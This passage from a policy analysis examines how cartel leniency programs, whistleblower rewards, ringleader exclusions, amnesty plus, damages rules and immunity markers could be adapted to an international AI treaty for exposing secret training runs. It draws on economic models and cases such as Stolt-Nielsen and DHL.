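Immunity only spares an employee a penalty, whereas a reward gives them something to gain. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, working paper 2005, journal article 2006) argues that rewards for employees can deter collusion more effectively than rewards for firms.

In one model, two firms collude, and any employee who knows about it can take evidence to the authority. If the authority offers a reward, the firm has to match it to keep its employees quiet. It has to pay every employee who knows, even if the authority would reward only the first to report, because any of them could be first. Suppose 20 employees know the secret, expect to spend their careers at the firm, and could each claim $3 million. At an interest rate of 5%, the firm has to pay each of them about $150,000 a year, or $3 million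 a year in total.

Rewards work better in combination with immunity for firms. Suppose that, without any rewards for employees, a firm would need $50 million on top of immunity before it betrayed its partner. Now add the $3 million reward for each employee:

- Without corporate immunity, a firm that betrays its partner still faces a fine if its own staff report it, so it must keep paying them. The rewards make collusion less profitable, but they do not make betrayal more attractive.
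- With corporate immunity, a firm that confesses can stop paying. Buying the silence of 20 employees costs $60 million over time, which is more than $50 million, so the firm does better by confessing.

If n employees know the secret and each could claim a reward B, a firm that would need R on top of immunity gains by confessing when nB is greater than R. If R is $50 million and only five employees know, each reward would have to exceed $10 million. A secret AI project that uses AI systems in place of researchers would therefore be harder to expose this way, because fewer people would know about it.

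Retaliation also weakens the effect of rewards. If an engineer would lose $2 million in earnings by reporting, a $3 million reward is worth a net $1 million, and the firm could keep 20 such employees quiet for $20 million. The model assumes that an employee's evidence is as good as the firm's, which is doubtful for an engineer who has seen only one part of a hidden project.

Aubert and colleagues expect firms to adapt by telling fewer people about the collusion and by keeping employees who know about it, even ones they would otherwise replace. Both make the firm less efficient, which makes collusion less profitable. An AI developer could still accept the lost efficiency if it valued the secret highly enough.

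### The antitrust reward program

The Antitrust Division began offering rewards to whistleblowers on July 8, 2025, according to the Justice Department (2025). Someone who volunteers original information can receive 15 to 30% of the money collected if the case brings in at least $1 million.

No statute lets the Division pay rewards itself. Linklaters' *The Check Is in the Mail* explains that the Division instead relies on the Postal Service's power to pay informants out of penalties. The crime must therefore affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) reports that lawyers expect the agencies to interpret this requirement broadly to attract as many reports as possible.

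Employees who took part in a cartel can qualify for the Justice Department's antitrust whistleblower program unless they coerced others or clearly led or started the cartel, according to Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*. The department's separate program for other corporate crimes, started in 2024, excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated". The antitrust rule suits a treaty better, because many of the people with evidence of a hidden training run will have worked on it.

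The Antitrust Division made its first whistleblower payment on January 29, 2026. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes a scheme at an online used-car auction company that EBLOCK Corporation bought in November 2020. Employees there shared confidential bids with people at another company, agreed on maximum bids and placed fake ones to raise prices. EBLOCK did not immediately stop the scheme, which continued until February 2022. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the whistleblower received $1 million, about 30% of the fine. The Postal Service was involved because the conspirators had sent documents by mail.

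This case shows that the Division will pay rewards at the top of the range. It is weaker evidence that rewards expose live cartels, since the collusion had ended more than three years before the program opened. The Justice Department has spoken of a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers, according to Arnold & Porter, but a count of tips would not show how many are useful. In fiscal year 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. An AI inspectorate would need enough staff to find the few good tips among thousands.

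A treaty would have to change two features of the program. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the Division has sole discretion over the size of each award, so an engineer could not know what a report would earn. The award is also a share of the money collected, and a shell company like Hao Global may have nothing to collect. A guaranteed minimum payment would solve both problems. The payment should also come early, because an engineer who has lost a job cannot wait years for a fine. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a fraud program that pays an up-front award for tips leading to criminal charges.

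### The race between a company and its staff

Glad, of the Antitrust Division, said in 2026 that rewards had added a second race, "insider against company", to the race between companies. A company that discovered a cartel could once spend weeks in committee deciding whether to confess, but now an employee may get to the Division before it decides. Glad expects this to matter especially when companies collude through software, because engineers, data scientists and product managers can all see how it works.

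For an AI treaty, the second race would matter most when a developer breaks the rules alone, with no partner who might report it. Suppose 20 employees know about a forbidden run, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 33%. Take the earlier gain of 30 and penalty of 100, ignore outside detection, and assume that any employee's evidence would convict the developer. Silence is then worth 30 − 33 = −3, while confessing first is worth zero, so the developer should confess. If only five employees know, the chance of a report falls to about 10%, silence is worth about +20, and the developer stays silent.

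The main objection is that rewards undermine internal reporting. Companies rely on employees to tell them about violations, and an employee who could earn millions by going to the government may never tell the employer. The company then cannot stop the violation, or confess in time to get automatic immunity. The authority may also end up with one person's account instead of the company's full records.

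This is a serious drawback if the company's leaders do not know about the violation. If they ordered it, an internal report only gives them a chance to destroy evidence and reveals who might talk. The threat of an outside report also gives companies a reason to take internal complaints seriously. Glad argues that companies still benefit from leniency if they reward employees for raising concerns, investigate quickly and report themselves.

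Many employees seem to report to their employer first. Beri and Baker found that half of the 30 whistleblowers they studied made their first report internally, while at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. But only four of the 30 used a channel that could have paid them, so the study is weak evidence of what employees do when they could be paid for reporting.

A treaty could preserve internal reporting by briefly holding an employee's place in line for immunity after they report to their company. If an engineer told the company on March 1 and the inspectorate on March 10, the inspectorate would treat March 1 as the date of the engineer's report. The company would have nine days to investigate and confess, and the engineer would not lose their place by waiting. The hold should be limited to a week or two, because a training run may last only 90 days. An engineer who suspected the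 company's leaders should be free to go straight to the inspectorate.

Compliance staff need a separate rule. Aubert and colleagues would bar lawyers and compliance officers from rewards, because companies will not confide in advisers who can profit by reporting them. But Glad lists compliance professionals among those who might contact the Division first. A reasonable compromise would let compliance officers claim a reward only if they had reported internally and the company had failed to act. That rule would have covered the Super Micro compliance staff if, as prosecutors allege, managers got around their audits. Lawyers should stay excluded, because a company that cannot safely ask for legal advice is less likely to confess.

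### What an engineer who took part would need

The draft treaties protect whistleblowers from retaliation but do not clearly protect accomplices from punishment. Beri and Baker's cases suggest that accomplices need both protections. In those cases, 20 to 33% of whistleblowers were complicit and 57 to 67% suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30%), and at least four people received death threats.

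Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 13 of the 30, and fear of legal consequences at least five. For many of the others, the evidence was unclear. Fear of prosecution is probably more common than these well-known cases suggest, because they include only people who came forward. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and 43% involve government bodies. The shares for complicity and retaliation have a margin of error of roughly 15 to 18 percentage points for a random sample of 30, even as estimates for the lists the cases came from.

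An engineer or executive who took part would need immunity to cover three things:

1. Prosecution. The promise has to bind prosecutors in every treaty country that could bring charges. An engineer who worked on the same project in two countries gains little from immunity in one.
2. Confidentiality. The MIRI draft already cancels nondisclosure agreements for protected reports. Immunity should also cover laws on trade secrets and state secrets, because the best evidence may be training logs that belong to the employer or a government.
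3. Treaty penalties. States might ban violators from AI work or refuse them visas. For a young researcher, losing the right to work in the field could be worse than a fine.

Immunity also conflicts with anonymity, because prosecutors cannot promise to spare someone they cannot identify. In a pilot program at the U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington, D.C., people can first give information anonymously, directly or through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves before prosecutors can decide whether to grant immunity. A treaty could use the same sequence and let only a few officials know the person's name. Keeping the name secret would be difficult under the MIRI draft, which requires the inspectorate to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments.

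Rewards may have to be very large to compete with AI salaries. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that Meta offered some of his staff $100 million to join. A 30% award would match that only if the fine exceeded $333 million. But most potential informants earn far less, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers in the study seemed to have a moral motive. For many engineers, removing the threat of prison and replacing several years' pay may be enough.

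### Who should have priority

An employee who reports first should keep full immunity and any reward, even if the firm later brings better evidence. Otherwise a firm could cancel an engineer's protection by sending in its lawyers the next day, and few engineers would risk going first. The firm's own treatment should depend on whether it had partners in the violation.

| Violation | If an employee reports first | If a firm reports first |
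|---|---|---|
| Inside one firm | Employee gets immunity and a reward; firm can earn only a small reduction | Firm gets immunity, which also covers current and former staff who cooperate |
| Shared by several firms | Employee gets immunity and a reward; the first firm to confess can still get immunity until the inspectorate can prove its case | First firm gets immunity, which also covers current and former staff who cooperate |

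When only one firm is involved, it must not be able to wait until an employee reports the violation and then claim full immunity. In the example with 20 informed employees, that option would raise the value of silence to the firm from −3 to +30. Even a 50% penalty reduction after an employee's report would make silence worth about +13, so the firm would still keep quiet.

The inspectorate could still reduce such a firm's penalty slightly if it surrenders every copy of a forbidden model, and add a heavy penalty for destroying evidence. An engineer may know about only two copies when the firm has made five, and a firm with nothing to gain may hide the other three.

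When several firms share in a violation, their distrust of each other gives each a reason to report first. Closing immunity to firms after an employee's report would remove that incentive. An engineer at the developer may not know who supplied the chips, while the data-center operator may have the invoices. Keeping immunity open for one firm gives the operator a reason to hand them over. It also encourages waiting less than it would if only one firm were involved, because a firm that waits may lose immunity to a partner.

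An AI treaty should not always give firms priority over individuals for immunity, because it has to work when a firm's leaders ordered the violation, and then an employee may be the only person at the firm willing to report it. Firms can usually supply more evidence and stop a violation immediately, so always putting them first would be the better rule if their leaders generally wanted to confess.

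## Setting terms for ringleaders, latecomers and repeat violators

After one party has won immunity, an inspectorate still has to decide what to offer the other participants, who may have evidence that the first confessor lacks. One of them may have organized the violation, and some may have broken the treaty before or be breaking it elsewhere. American and European competition authorities have different rules for these parties, and the stricter rule is not always better.

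### Discounts for later confessors

The United States gives immunity to only one organization per conspiracy. Under the US Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, its manual's chapter on criminal antitrust cases, a firm that reports itself but misses the conditions for leniency cannot avoid charges and has to negotiate a plea. Prosecutors decide how valuable its help is. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) cites a department official who said that as many as four more firms could get discounts of up to 25–30%.

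The EU publishes its leniency discounts in advance. According to the European Commission's *Leniency* page, the first firm to add significant evidence after another firm has won immunity gets 30–50% off its fine. The next gets 20–30% off, and any others get up to 20%. The evidence has to make the Commission better able to prove the violation.

These discounts make waiting less dangerous. In the earlier example of the developer and the operator, the penalty was 100, the gain was 30 and the chance of outside detection was 10%. If the operator confessed first, the developer could still confess second for 40% off and lose 60 instead of 100. The developer would then try to confess first only if it thought the operator was at least 40% likely to confess, up from 29% without the discount.

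The 40% discount for the second party to confess also helps when the first confessor's evidence is weak. In the earlier case where the operator's evidence gave only an even chance of convicting a silent developer, the developer had no reason to race to confess. With the discount, it should confess if it thinks the operator is more than 50% likely to do so.

European cases suggest that authorities often need the extra evidence. Marshall and colleagues reviewed Commission decisions from 2001 to 2012 covering cartels in 101 products. A firm got full immunity in 55 of them, and at least one firm got some reduction in 87. In the other 32, at least one firm cooperated but none got full immunity. We can't tell how many of these firms would have confessed earlier if the Commission had offered latecomers nothing.

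An AI scheme should give immunity to the first firm to confess and a smaller, published discount to the second. A 25% discount would raise the threshold in the first example only to 35%. To earn it, the second firm should have to supply something the inspectors lack, such as the location of another copy of a forbidden model.

### Whether ringleaders should get immunity

The American policy denies leniency to a firm that coerced others into a cartel or clearly led or started it. The EU denies immunity only to firms that forced others to join or stay in a cartel, and those firms can still get a reduced fine, according to its note to the OECD. *Denying Leniency to Cartel Instigators* (Chen, Ghosh and Ross, 2013) reports that Australia and Brazil have ringleader exclusions, while the EU and Canada dropped theirs.

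Chen and colleagues model two firms, one of which, chosen at random, can propose a cartel. If the organizer cannot get leniency, it faces a harsher expected punishment than its partner, so it may decide not to propose a cartel. But it also has nothing to gain by confessing, so its partner can trust it more. They find that excluding ringleaders from leniency can therefore lead to either more or fewer cartels. Exclusion also makes members of an existing cartel less likely to report it.

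The effect of denying a ringleader immunity depends heavily on the chance of outside detection. Suppose the operator organized the violation and cannot get immunity. If the chance of outside detection is 10%, the developer needs 29% distrust before it confesses, but it now has no reason to expect the operator to confess, so both stay silent. If the chance is 40%, the developer confesses even if it trusts the operator completely. The operator then loses 100, compared with an average of 50 if both could race for immunity.

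Denying leniency to ringleaders punishes organizers most when inspectors are already good at finding violations, and helps keep violations secret when they are not. It does less damage in a larger group. If five firms share a secret, four can still race to confess, but if only two share it, the other firm has no one left to race.

Other models also give mixed results. Chen and colleagues describe one by Bos and Wandschneider in which excluding ringleaders from leniency generally lowers cartel prices but sometimes raises them. *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies* (Charistos 2019) summarizes another, by Blatter and colleagues, in which exclusion can help if the firms hold evidence of similar strength.

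Experiments suggest that excluding ringleaders from leniency makes it less effective. Bigoni and colleagues found in 2012 that exclusion deterred fewer cartels and led to higher prices in those that remained. Clemens and Rau found in 2019 that it made participants less likely to report a cartel.

Real ringleaders seem willing to confess. Marvão (2014), in *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information*, found in EU and American data that the first firm to report was more likely to be a leader or a repeat offender. A possible explanation, from Marvão's model, is that the firm expecting the largest fine gains most from immunity, so it will confess at a lower perceived risk of conviction. If that is right, excluding leaders turns away some of the firms most willing to confess. But the data cover only cartels that authorities caught, and the correlation does not show why these firms came forward.

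Charistos proposes a compromise: a ringleader can get immunity only by confessing before an investigation opens. The ringleader then has a reason to betray its partner early, but faces the full penalty if it waits. In Charistos's two-firm model, this rule deters cartels better than excluding ringleaders entirely and at least as well as not excluding them.

### The ringleader in an AI violation

The leader of an AI violation may be hard to identify. Suppose an official suggests a secret training run to a lab, and the lab then recruits a data-center operator and a chip broker. The operator would see the lab as the originator, while the lab would blame the government. Under the American rule, the lab's lawyers would have to predict whom the inspectorate would treat as the originator. Their best evidence might be a conversation the official would deny or a document the lab could not legally disclose,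 so many lawyers would probably advise the lab not to come forward.

The lab would also be the worst party to exclude from leniency, because it has the training logs and knows where the model is, while the operator may have only contracts and power bills. In Blatter and colleagues' model, exclusion is useful when the parties hold similar evidence, which is far from the case here.

If the inspectorate treated the government as the ringleader, the lab could still seek immunity. Excluding the government from leniency would lose few reports in this case, because a government that ordered the run is unlikely to try to report it before its own lab does.

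An AI scheme should therefore grant organizers immunity if they confess before an inquiry opens, and at most a reduced penalty if they confess afterwards. It should deny them rewards, so that nobody can profit by starting a violation and then reporting it. A party that coerced others should not get immunity, but a lab that only passed on its government's threats to a supplier should count as coerced too. Otherwise a government could disqualify its lab from immunity by making the lab deliver the threat.

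### Revealing a second violation

In 1997 the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche settled American charges over a citric acid cartel while it was also fixing vitamin prices. According to Marshall and colleagues, lawyers in the citric acid case asked a Roche employee, Kuno Sommer, about a vitamins cartel, and he denied knowing of one, although he knew that Roche staff met competitors at least every quarter to fix prices and divide customers. The vitamins cartel continued until another member's confession helped expose it. Roche then paid a $500 million fine in the United States, and Sommer served four months in prison and paid $100,000 for price fixing and perjury.

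In 1999 the Justice Department introduced amnesty plus, which reduces a firm's penalty in one case if it reveals a second violation that prosecutors didn't know about. The firm can also get immunity for the second violation. Under the corresponding policy, penalty plus, prosecutors ask for a fine or prison sentence at or above the top of the normal range if the firm says nothing about a second cartel and they later prove its involvement. The EU's leniency rules have neither policy.

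To see how the two work together, suppose prosecutors have caught a firm in one cartel, for which it owes 100. Its second cartel would earn it another 30 and carries a fine of 200, with a 10% chance of discovery. These are invented numbers, and they ignore the chance that a partner confesses:

| Rule | Value of silence about the second cartel | Value of confessing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the second cartel only | +10 | 0 |
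| Amnesty plus, taking 25 off the first fine | +10 | +25 |
| Amnesty plus, and penalty plus raising the second fine to 300 | 0 | +25 |

Linking the two cases can also help violators. Lefouili and Roux modeled amnesty plus in 2012 and found that it could either deter cartels or stabilize them. A firm that can reveal a second cartel expects a discount if the authority catches it in the first, which makes the first less risky.

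Marshall and colleagues warn that firms may set up a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product to protect a valuable one. If one firm confesses to the valuable cartel, its partners face prosecution and have a reason to report the minor one. That threat discourages each firm from confessing to the valuable cartel.

The developer and the operator could do the same by hiding a few unregistered chips together. If the developer then confessed to the training run, the operator could reduce its own penalty by reporting the chips. If the developer's penalty for the chips were 20, the level of distrust at which it would confess would rise from 29% to 50%. The developer could avoid this by confessing to both violations, but its board may not know about the chips.

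Many firms take part in more than one cartel. Marshall and colleagues count 74 firms that the Commission caught colluding in more than one product between 2001 and 2012. Roche colluded in 13 products and the German chemical company BASF in 11, and neither got full immunity for any of them. A lab that hides a large training run would probably also be hiding unregistered chips or false declarations.

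An AI scheme should use both policies, with limits on each. The discount in the first case should be no more than, say, a quarter of the penalty the second violation would have brought, so that revealing a trivial violation earns only a small discount. The first confessor should also have 30 days to search for related violations and add them to its immunity, which would weaken the partners' threat. Penalty plus should apply only if the firm's leaders knew about the second violation or could have found it with a reasonable search.

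### Confessions planned in advance

If immunity is too generous, firms can plan to collude, report themselves and start again. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, call this strategy "collude and report" and calculate when it is profitable.

In their model, two firms each face a fine F, and the authority has a chance α of catching them in each period. If neither reports, each expects to pay αF. If both plan to report, each has an even chance of being first. Let L be the share of the fine that the authority waives for the first confessor, so that 1 means full immunity and anything higher includes a reward. Each firm then expects to pay

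(1 − L/2)F

Reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent if L is greater than 2(1 − α). When the chance of being caught is 10%, L has to exceed 1.8, which means full immunity plus a reward worth 80% of the fine. With full immunity and no reward, each firm would pay half the fine on average by reporting, compared with a tenth by staying silent. Immunity without a reward therefore makes reporting cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 50%.

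Collusion becomes attractive if both firms can get immunity, because they can then confess together and pay no fine. This is another reason to keep discounts for latecomers small. In Chen and Rey's model, if both confessors get the same discount, the best policy is to offer none.

A larger L makes each firm readier to cheat on the cartel and report it, but it also makes planned confession cheaper. Chen and Rey find that the best balance is

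L = (1 − α) / (1 − δ/2)

where δ is how much a firm values profit in the next period compared with the same profit now. With a 10% chance of detection and a δ of 0.9, L is about 1.64. The first confessor should then get immunity and a reward worth 64% of the fine. Spagnolo's proposal would pay it the other firm's entire fine.

A laboratory experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, which Chen and Rey discuss, fits this analysis. When only the first to confess got full immunity, participants never adopted the strategy of colluding and reporting in every period. When each got a 90% fine reduction even if both reported, more than 70% adopted it.

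Chen and Rey show that denying leniency to repeat offenders, as Greece does, can backfire. Two firms could report once, lose their right to leniency, and then collude again knowing that neither would gain by confessing. In Chen and Rey's basic model, the ban makes leniency completely ineffective. That result assumes that the same firms can restart their cartel immediately, which a watchful authority could prevent.

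Chen and Rey prefer closer supervision of an industry after a cartel comes to light. The supervision makes planned confession less profitable because it delays the firms' return to collusion. It also lets the authority offer more generous immunity to others. Even with supervision, barring repeat offenders from leniency makes it less effective.

The United States has no such ban. According to the US Department of Justice, prosecutors consider a firm's criminal history when deciding whether late immunity would be unfair to others, but not when a firm reports before an investigation. Prison is another safeguard. Wouter Wils, a competition law scholar whom Chen and Rey quote, thinks firms are very unlikely to take turns confessing where individuals can go to prison.

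An AI lab might need to exploit leniency only once. It could finish a forbidden run, learn what it wanted and then claim immunity. Barring repeat offenders from leniency would not stop this. The American policy requires a firm to report promptly after discovering a violation, and a lab whose leaders planned the run could hardly meet that condition. But a strict deadline would also turn away a lab that wanted to confess after hesitating for three months.

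It would be better to take away what the lab gained. In return for immunity, the lab should hand over every copy of the model, stop using the results and accept resident inspectors for perhaps two years. A lab that confesses before the run finishes should get better terms, such as a shorter inspection period. Repeat violators should remain eligible for immunity but not for rewards.

### Damages suits

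Customers can still sue a firm that has immunity, and the firm's confession can help them win by confirming that the cartel existed.

Suppose three firms each overcharge their customers by 10. American courts can triple damages and hold any one member liable for the whole cartel, so a single firm could owe 90. The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 reduced this liability for firms that receive leniency and help the claimants. Such a firm owes only the actual harm from its own sales, which is 10 in this example.

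European courts do not triple damages, but one cartel member could still owe the full 30. Under the EU's 2014 directive on antitrust damages, an immunity winner is normally liable only to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. Other victims can claim from it only if the rest of the cartel cannot pay them in full. The directive also bars courts from ordering anyone to disclose the firm's leniency statement.

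These limits can greatly affect the decision to confess. In the earlier example, if the developer still had to pay 30 of the 100 after confessing, it would confess only if its distrust of the operator reached 59%. If those 30 are tripled damages and the law cuts them to 10 for the first confessor, the threshold falls to 40%.

### What a confessing AI firm would still face

A secret training run does not overcharge anyone, so the claims against an AI firm would be different. Some could be larger than the treaty penalty:

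| Who could act against the firm | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| Customers | Inspectors shut down a model that they had paid to use |
| Investors | The firm told them that it was obeying the treaty |
| Suppliers | They lost export rights because the firm lied about its chips |
| People harmed by the model | It caused injury or financial loss |
| Other agencies | The violation also involved smuggling, fraud or false statements |
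| Governments as customers | They no longer trust the firm with public contracts |

Treaty members would need national laws to limit the private claims. The first confessor should owe only for the losses it caused, and courts should not be able to order the release of its confession. In return, it should help claimants pursue the other participants. If those participants cannot pay, people the model injured should still be able to recover the rest from the confessor, as victims can under the EU directive.

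Immunity from treaty penalties would not protect a firm from prosecution for related crimes. In the United States, the general self-disclosure policy that Paul, Weiss describes could help, but it has its own conditions, so a firm could qualify for treaty immunity and still face fraud charges. A treaty should require prosecutors to decide on treaty immunity and related charges together, before the firm hands over its full evidence.

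A company that buys a violator may also take on its liabilities. Under US antitrust rules, a buyer can expect to avoid charges only if it discloses the cartel before the purchase closes and agrees to delay the deal. An AI treaty should set the same deadline. Otherwise, a developer could buy the data-center operator that shares its secret, then wait to see whether inspectors noticed the violation before deciding whether to confess.

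## Running the queue when confessors must file in several countries

A firm that wants immunity has to show that it confessed before its partners did, and if it broke the law in several countries, it may have to show this in each of them. Authorities keep track of the order by giving a firm a marker, which reserves its place in the queue for a limited time while it gathers evidence.

### From the first call to final immunity

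Stolt-Nielsen, a Luxembourg tanker company, went through most of an American application in under two months. From 1998 it had divided up customers with two competitors, Odfjell of Norway and Jo Tankers of the Netherlands. The dates below come from the judge in its later court case, Kauffman (2007), in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A*:

| Stage | What the firm does | Stolt-Nielsen's dates |
|---|---|---|
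| Inquiry | Asks whether immunity is still available | Late November 2002 |
| Marker | Gives an outline of the cartel and reserves its place | 17 December 2002 |
| Internal investigation | Interviews staff and searches its files | December and early January |
| Evidence | Tells prosecutors what it has found | 8 January 2003 |
| Conditional immunity | Signs an agreement, including a promise that it has stopped | 15 January 2003 |
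| Cooperation | Supplies documents and witnesses against the others | Until 8 April 2003 |
| Final immunity | Shows that it has kept its promises | Never reached |

A firm's lawyer can often ask whether immunity is available without naming the client. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), the lawyer names the product and promises that the client will apply at once if immunity is available. Without that promise, a cartel member could call regularly to check whether its partners had confessed. A more cautious firm can make a hypothetical application, in which its lawyer lists the evidence and gives the sector, the countries and the rough duration, but not the participants. If the Commission finds the list sufficient, the firm must then hand over the evidence.

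Stolt-Nielsen had its marker for 29 days before it signed the agreement. In the United States, 30 days is a common starting period. The Commission generally gives one month, or longer for cartels that cover many countries, and can extend the period if the firm shows progress. The article *Markers for applications for immunity from fines* in a 2019 directive lets the EU's national authorities set the length case by case and allows them to refuse a marker.

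Conditional immunity protects a firm as long as it meets the conditions, which in the EU include keeping its application secret. The European Commission has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the tobacco company Deltafina, which had told other cartel members that it had applied. The Commission may let a firm take part in the cartel a little longer, because a sudden absence from a meeting could warn the others before a raid. Immunity becomes final only when the Commission decides the case, which can take years.

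Authorities want firms to ask for a marker before the firms have all the facts. In September 2026 Glad, of the Antitrust Division, urged companies to do so at the first sign of wrongdoing, without finishing an internal investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Suppose there is a 3% chance each week that a partner or an employee reports first. A firm that investigates for six weeks before applying has a 17% chance of losing its place, while one that gets a marker on the first day can investigate without that risk. An early marker also settles which rules apply, because prosecutors use the version of the policy in force when the firm received its marker, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025).

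### What a broken promise costs

Stolt-Nielsen's evidence helped convict both of its partners, Odfjell and Jo Tankers. The two companies paid fines totaling $62 million, and three of their executives went to prison for three or four months. Before Stolt-Nielsen came forward, the Antitrust Division did not have enough evidence to convict anyone in the industry.

The Division then acted against Stolt-Nielsen, the company that had confessed. In the agreement, Stolt-Nielsen had stated that after discovering the cartel it took "prompt and effective action" to end its part in it. Its general counsel had raised concerns in early 2002, and that March the company introduced a strict antitrust policy. But a Jo Tankers employee told prosecutors that the collusion had continued after that. On April 8, 2003, the Division suspended the agreement. In June, agents arrested the Stolt-Nielsen manager who had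 found the company's lawyer the most damaging customer list, and in March 2004 the Division revoked the immunity.

Stolt-Nielsen sued to stop the prosecution. *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States* (Savage, 2005) held that the government could not cancel a leniency agreement unless a court first found a breach. An appeals court reversed because American courts cannot forbid prosecutors to bring charges. The company could use the agreement as a defense only after an indictment, which came in September 2006.

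Judge Kauffman dismissed the indictment on November 29, 2007. The agreement did not define "discovery" or "prompt and effective action", and did not say by when the collusion must have ended. The only date in it was the day of signing. Because the Division had written the agreement, he resolved these ambiguities in the company's favor. He also found no credible evidence that Stolt-Nielsen had colluded after March 2002. The Division had suspended the agreement based on the account of one witness, who received immunity himself, and had never asked the two accused executives for theirs.

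The Department of Justice countered in its brief that it had acted on information it learned only after signing and had not received what the agreement promised. According to May (2007), the department said it was disappointed by the ruling but would not appeal.

The company won, but only after more than four and a half years of uncertainty while prosecutors held its confession. Other firms still applied for leniency, but the dispute may have deterred some, since even a modest chance that prosecutors will ignore immunity makes confessing much less attractive.

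An AI agreement should replace words like "prompt" with facts that inspectors can check. It could state, for instance, that the listed chips stopped working on the training run by 14:00 on May 3 and that the inspectorate holds every saved copy of the model named in an annex. The lab should lose its immunity over a copy its leaders hid, but not over one they could not have known about.

The inspectorate should also give the confessor written reasons and time to answer before suspending anything. Before any prosecutor brings charges, an independent panel should decide whether there was a serious breach. In the United States this would probably need a statute, given the appeals court's ruling. If the panel revokes immunity, prosecutors should not be able to use the confession, though inspectors could still shut down the run.

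### First in one country and second in another

A marker normally holds a place in only one country's queue, and a firm that confesses in one country may alert the authorities in others. If a firm has an independent 90% chance of being first in each of five countries, it has only a 59% chance of being first in all of them.

Missing out on immunity in one country can be enough to keep a firm quiet. In the two-party example, suppose 60 of the developer's penalty of 100 comes from its home country and 40 from a second country. If the developer wins immunity only at home, and its confession leads the second country to punish it, it still pays 40. It would then confess only if it thought the operator was at least 67% likely to confess, compared with 29% when immunity covers the whole penalty.

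The logistics company DHL lost its place in Italy this way. It had reported a cartel among freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies' goods. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016), in the case DHL Express (Italy) v AGCM, sets out the applications. The AGCM is Italy's competition authority, and Schenker was a competitor owned by Deutsche Bahn:

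| Date | Applicant | Authority | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2007 | DHL | European Commission | International freight forwarding |
| July 12, 2007 | DHL | AGCM | Sea and air according to the AGCM; the whole market according to DHL |
| November 19, 2007 | Deutsche Bahn, partly for Schenker | European Commission | Road |
| December 12, 2007 | Schenker | AGCM | Road in Italy |
| December 20, 2007 | DHL | European Commission | Further information on road in Italy |
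| May 12, 2008 | Agility, another competitor | AGCM | Road in Italy |
| June 23, 2008 | DHL | AGCM | Road, as a supplement to its July application |

In September 2007 the Commission gave DHL conditional immunity for sea, air and road freight. In June 2008 it decided to pursue only air freight and left the rest to national authorities. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, then took up the road cartel. It imposed no fine on Schenker, which it treated as the first to report the cartel. DHL received a reduced fine, which Noerr's *ECJ* (2016) puts at €6.6 million.

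DHL argued that its July application also covered road, and that it gave no examples of road conduct only because it had not yet found any. It wanted the AGCM to read that application in light of the one in Brussels. The Court of Justice ruled that the two applications had no legal link, even if they described the same cartel. Each authority runs its own program, and the applicant has to make the scope of each application clear. The AGCM did not have to ask DHL or the Commission what DHL had meant.

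This result is harsh, but Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had a reasonable case. Schenker gave it information on the road cartel six months before DHL did. Even if the AGCM had treated DHL's December report to the Commission as filed in Italy the same day, Schenker would still have been eight days ahead. DHL could rank first only if the AGCM backdated DHL's information on the road cartel to an earlier application that, on the AGCM's reading, did not mention road.

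The Court also saw an advantage in separate queues. A firm that confesses second to the Commission can still win full immunity from a national authority if the Commission leaves the case to that authority, so more firms have a reason to apply. But separate queues also make it less dangerous to let a partner confess first, and they leave the first confessor exposed in every country where it did not file.

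### Summary applications, waivers and the global marker

DHL's July filing was a summary application, a short description of the cartel that a firm files with a national authority while the Commission considers its full application. At the time, national authorities could choose whether to accept summary applications. The 2019 directive requires them to accept one when the firm has applied to the Commission over a cartel affecting more than three member states. If the Commission later leaves the case to a national authority, the firm gets time to submit a full application there, which is treated as filed on the date of the summary application.

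Member states had to put the directive into national law by February 2021, according to the European Commission. The directive's leniency chapter, *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels*, also entitles an applicant to a written receipt with the date and time. But if the AGCM's reading was right, the directive would not have protected DHL, because a firm keeps its date only if the summary covers the same products, territories and period as its application in Brussels. A firm that learns something new therefore still has to update every filing.

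A waiver is a confessor's permission for authorities to share its confession, which they normally keep confidential even from one another. With waivers, authorities can raid several offices on the same morning and avoid questioning the same witness repeatedly. But a waiver does not reserve a place in any authority's queue, so a firm that signs one too early could give evidence to an authority that has not promised it leniency.

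A single global marker would reserve a firm the same place in every country's queue, but none exists. Even the EU has no single marker that covers both the Commission and the national authorities. The law firm Steptoe used the DHL case to argue for a single marker in *Resolving the Leniency Equation*. Morrison Foerster's *Spill the Beans* lists the lack of one among the pressures on firms considering leniency. A global marker would require each country to honor a foreign authority's promises, even to firms that harmed that country's consumers.

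Mfundo Ngobese, writing in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019), suggests that a country adopting leniency may do better to avoid close regional cooperation at first and add it once the early applications decline. That makes sense if firms fear that confessing in one country will expose them in its neighbors. They would have less to fear if their immunity also applied wherever the evidence was shared.

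### One marker for an AI treaty

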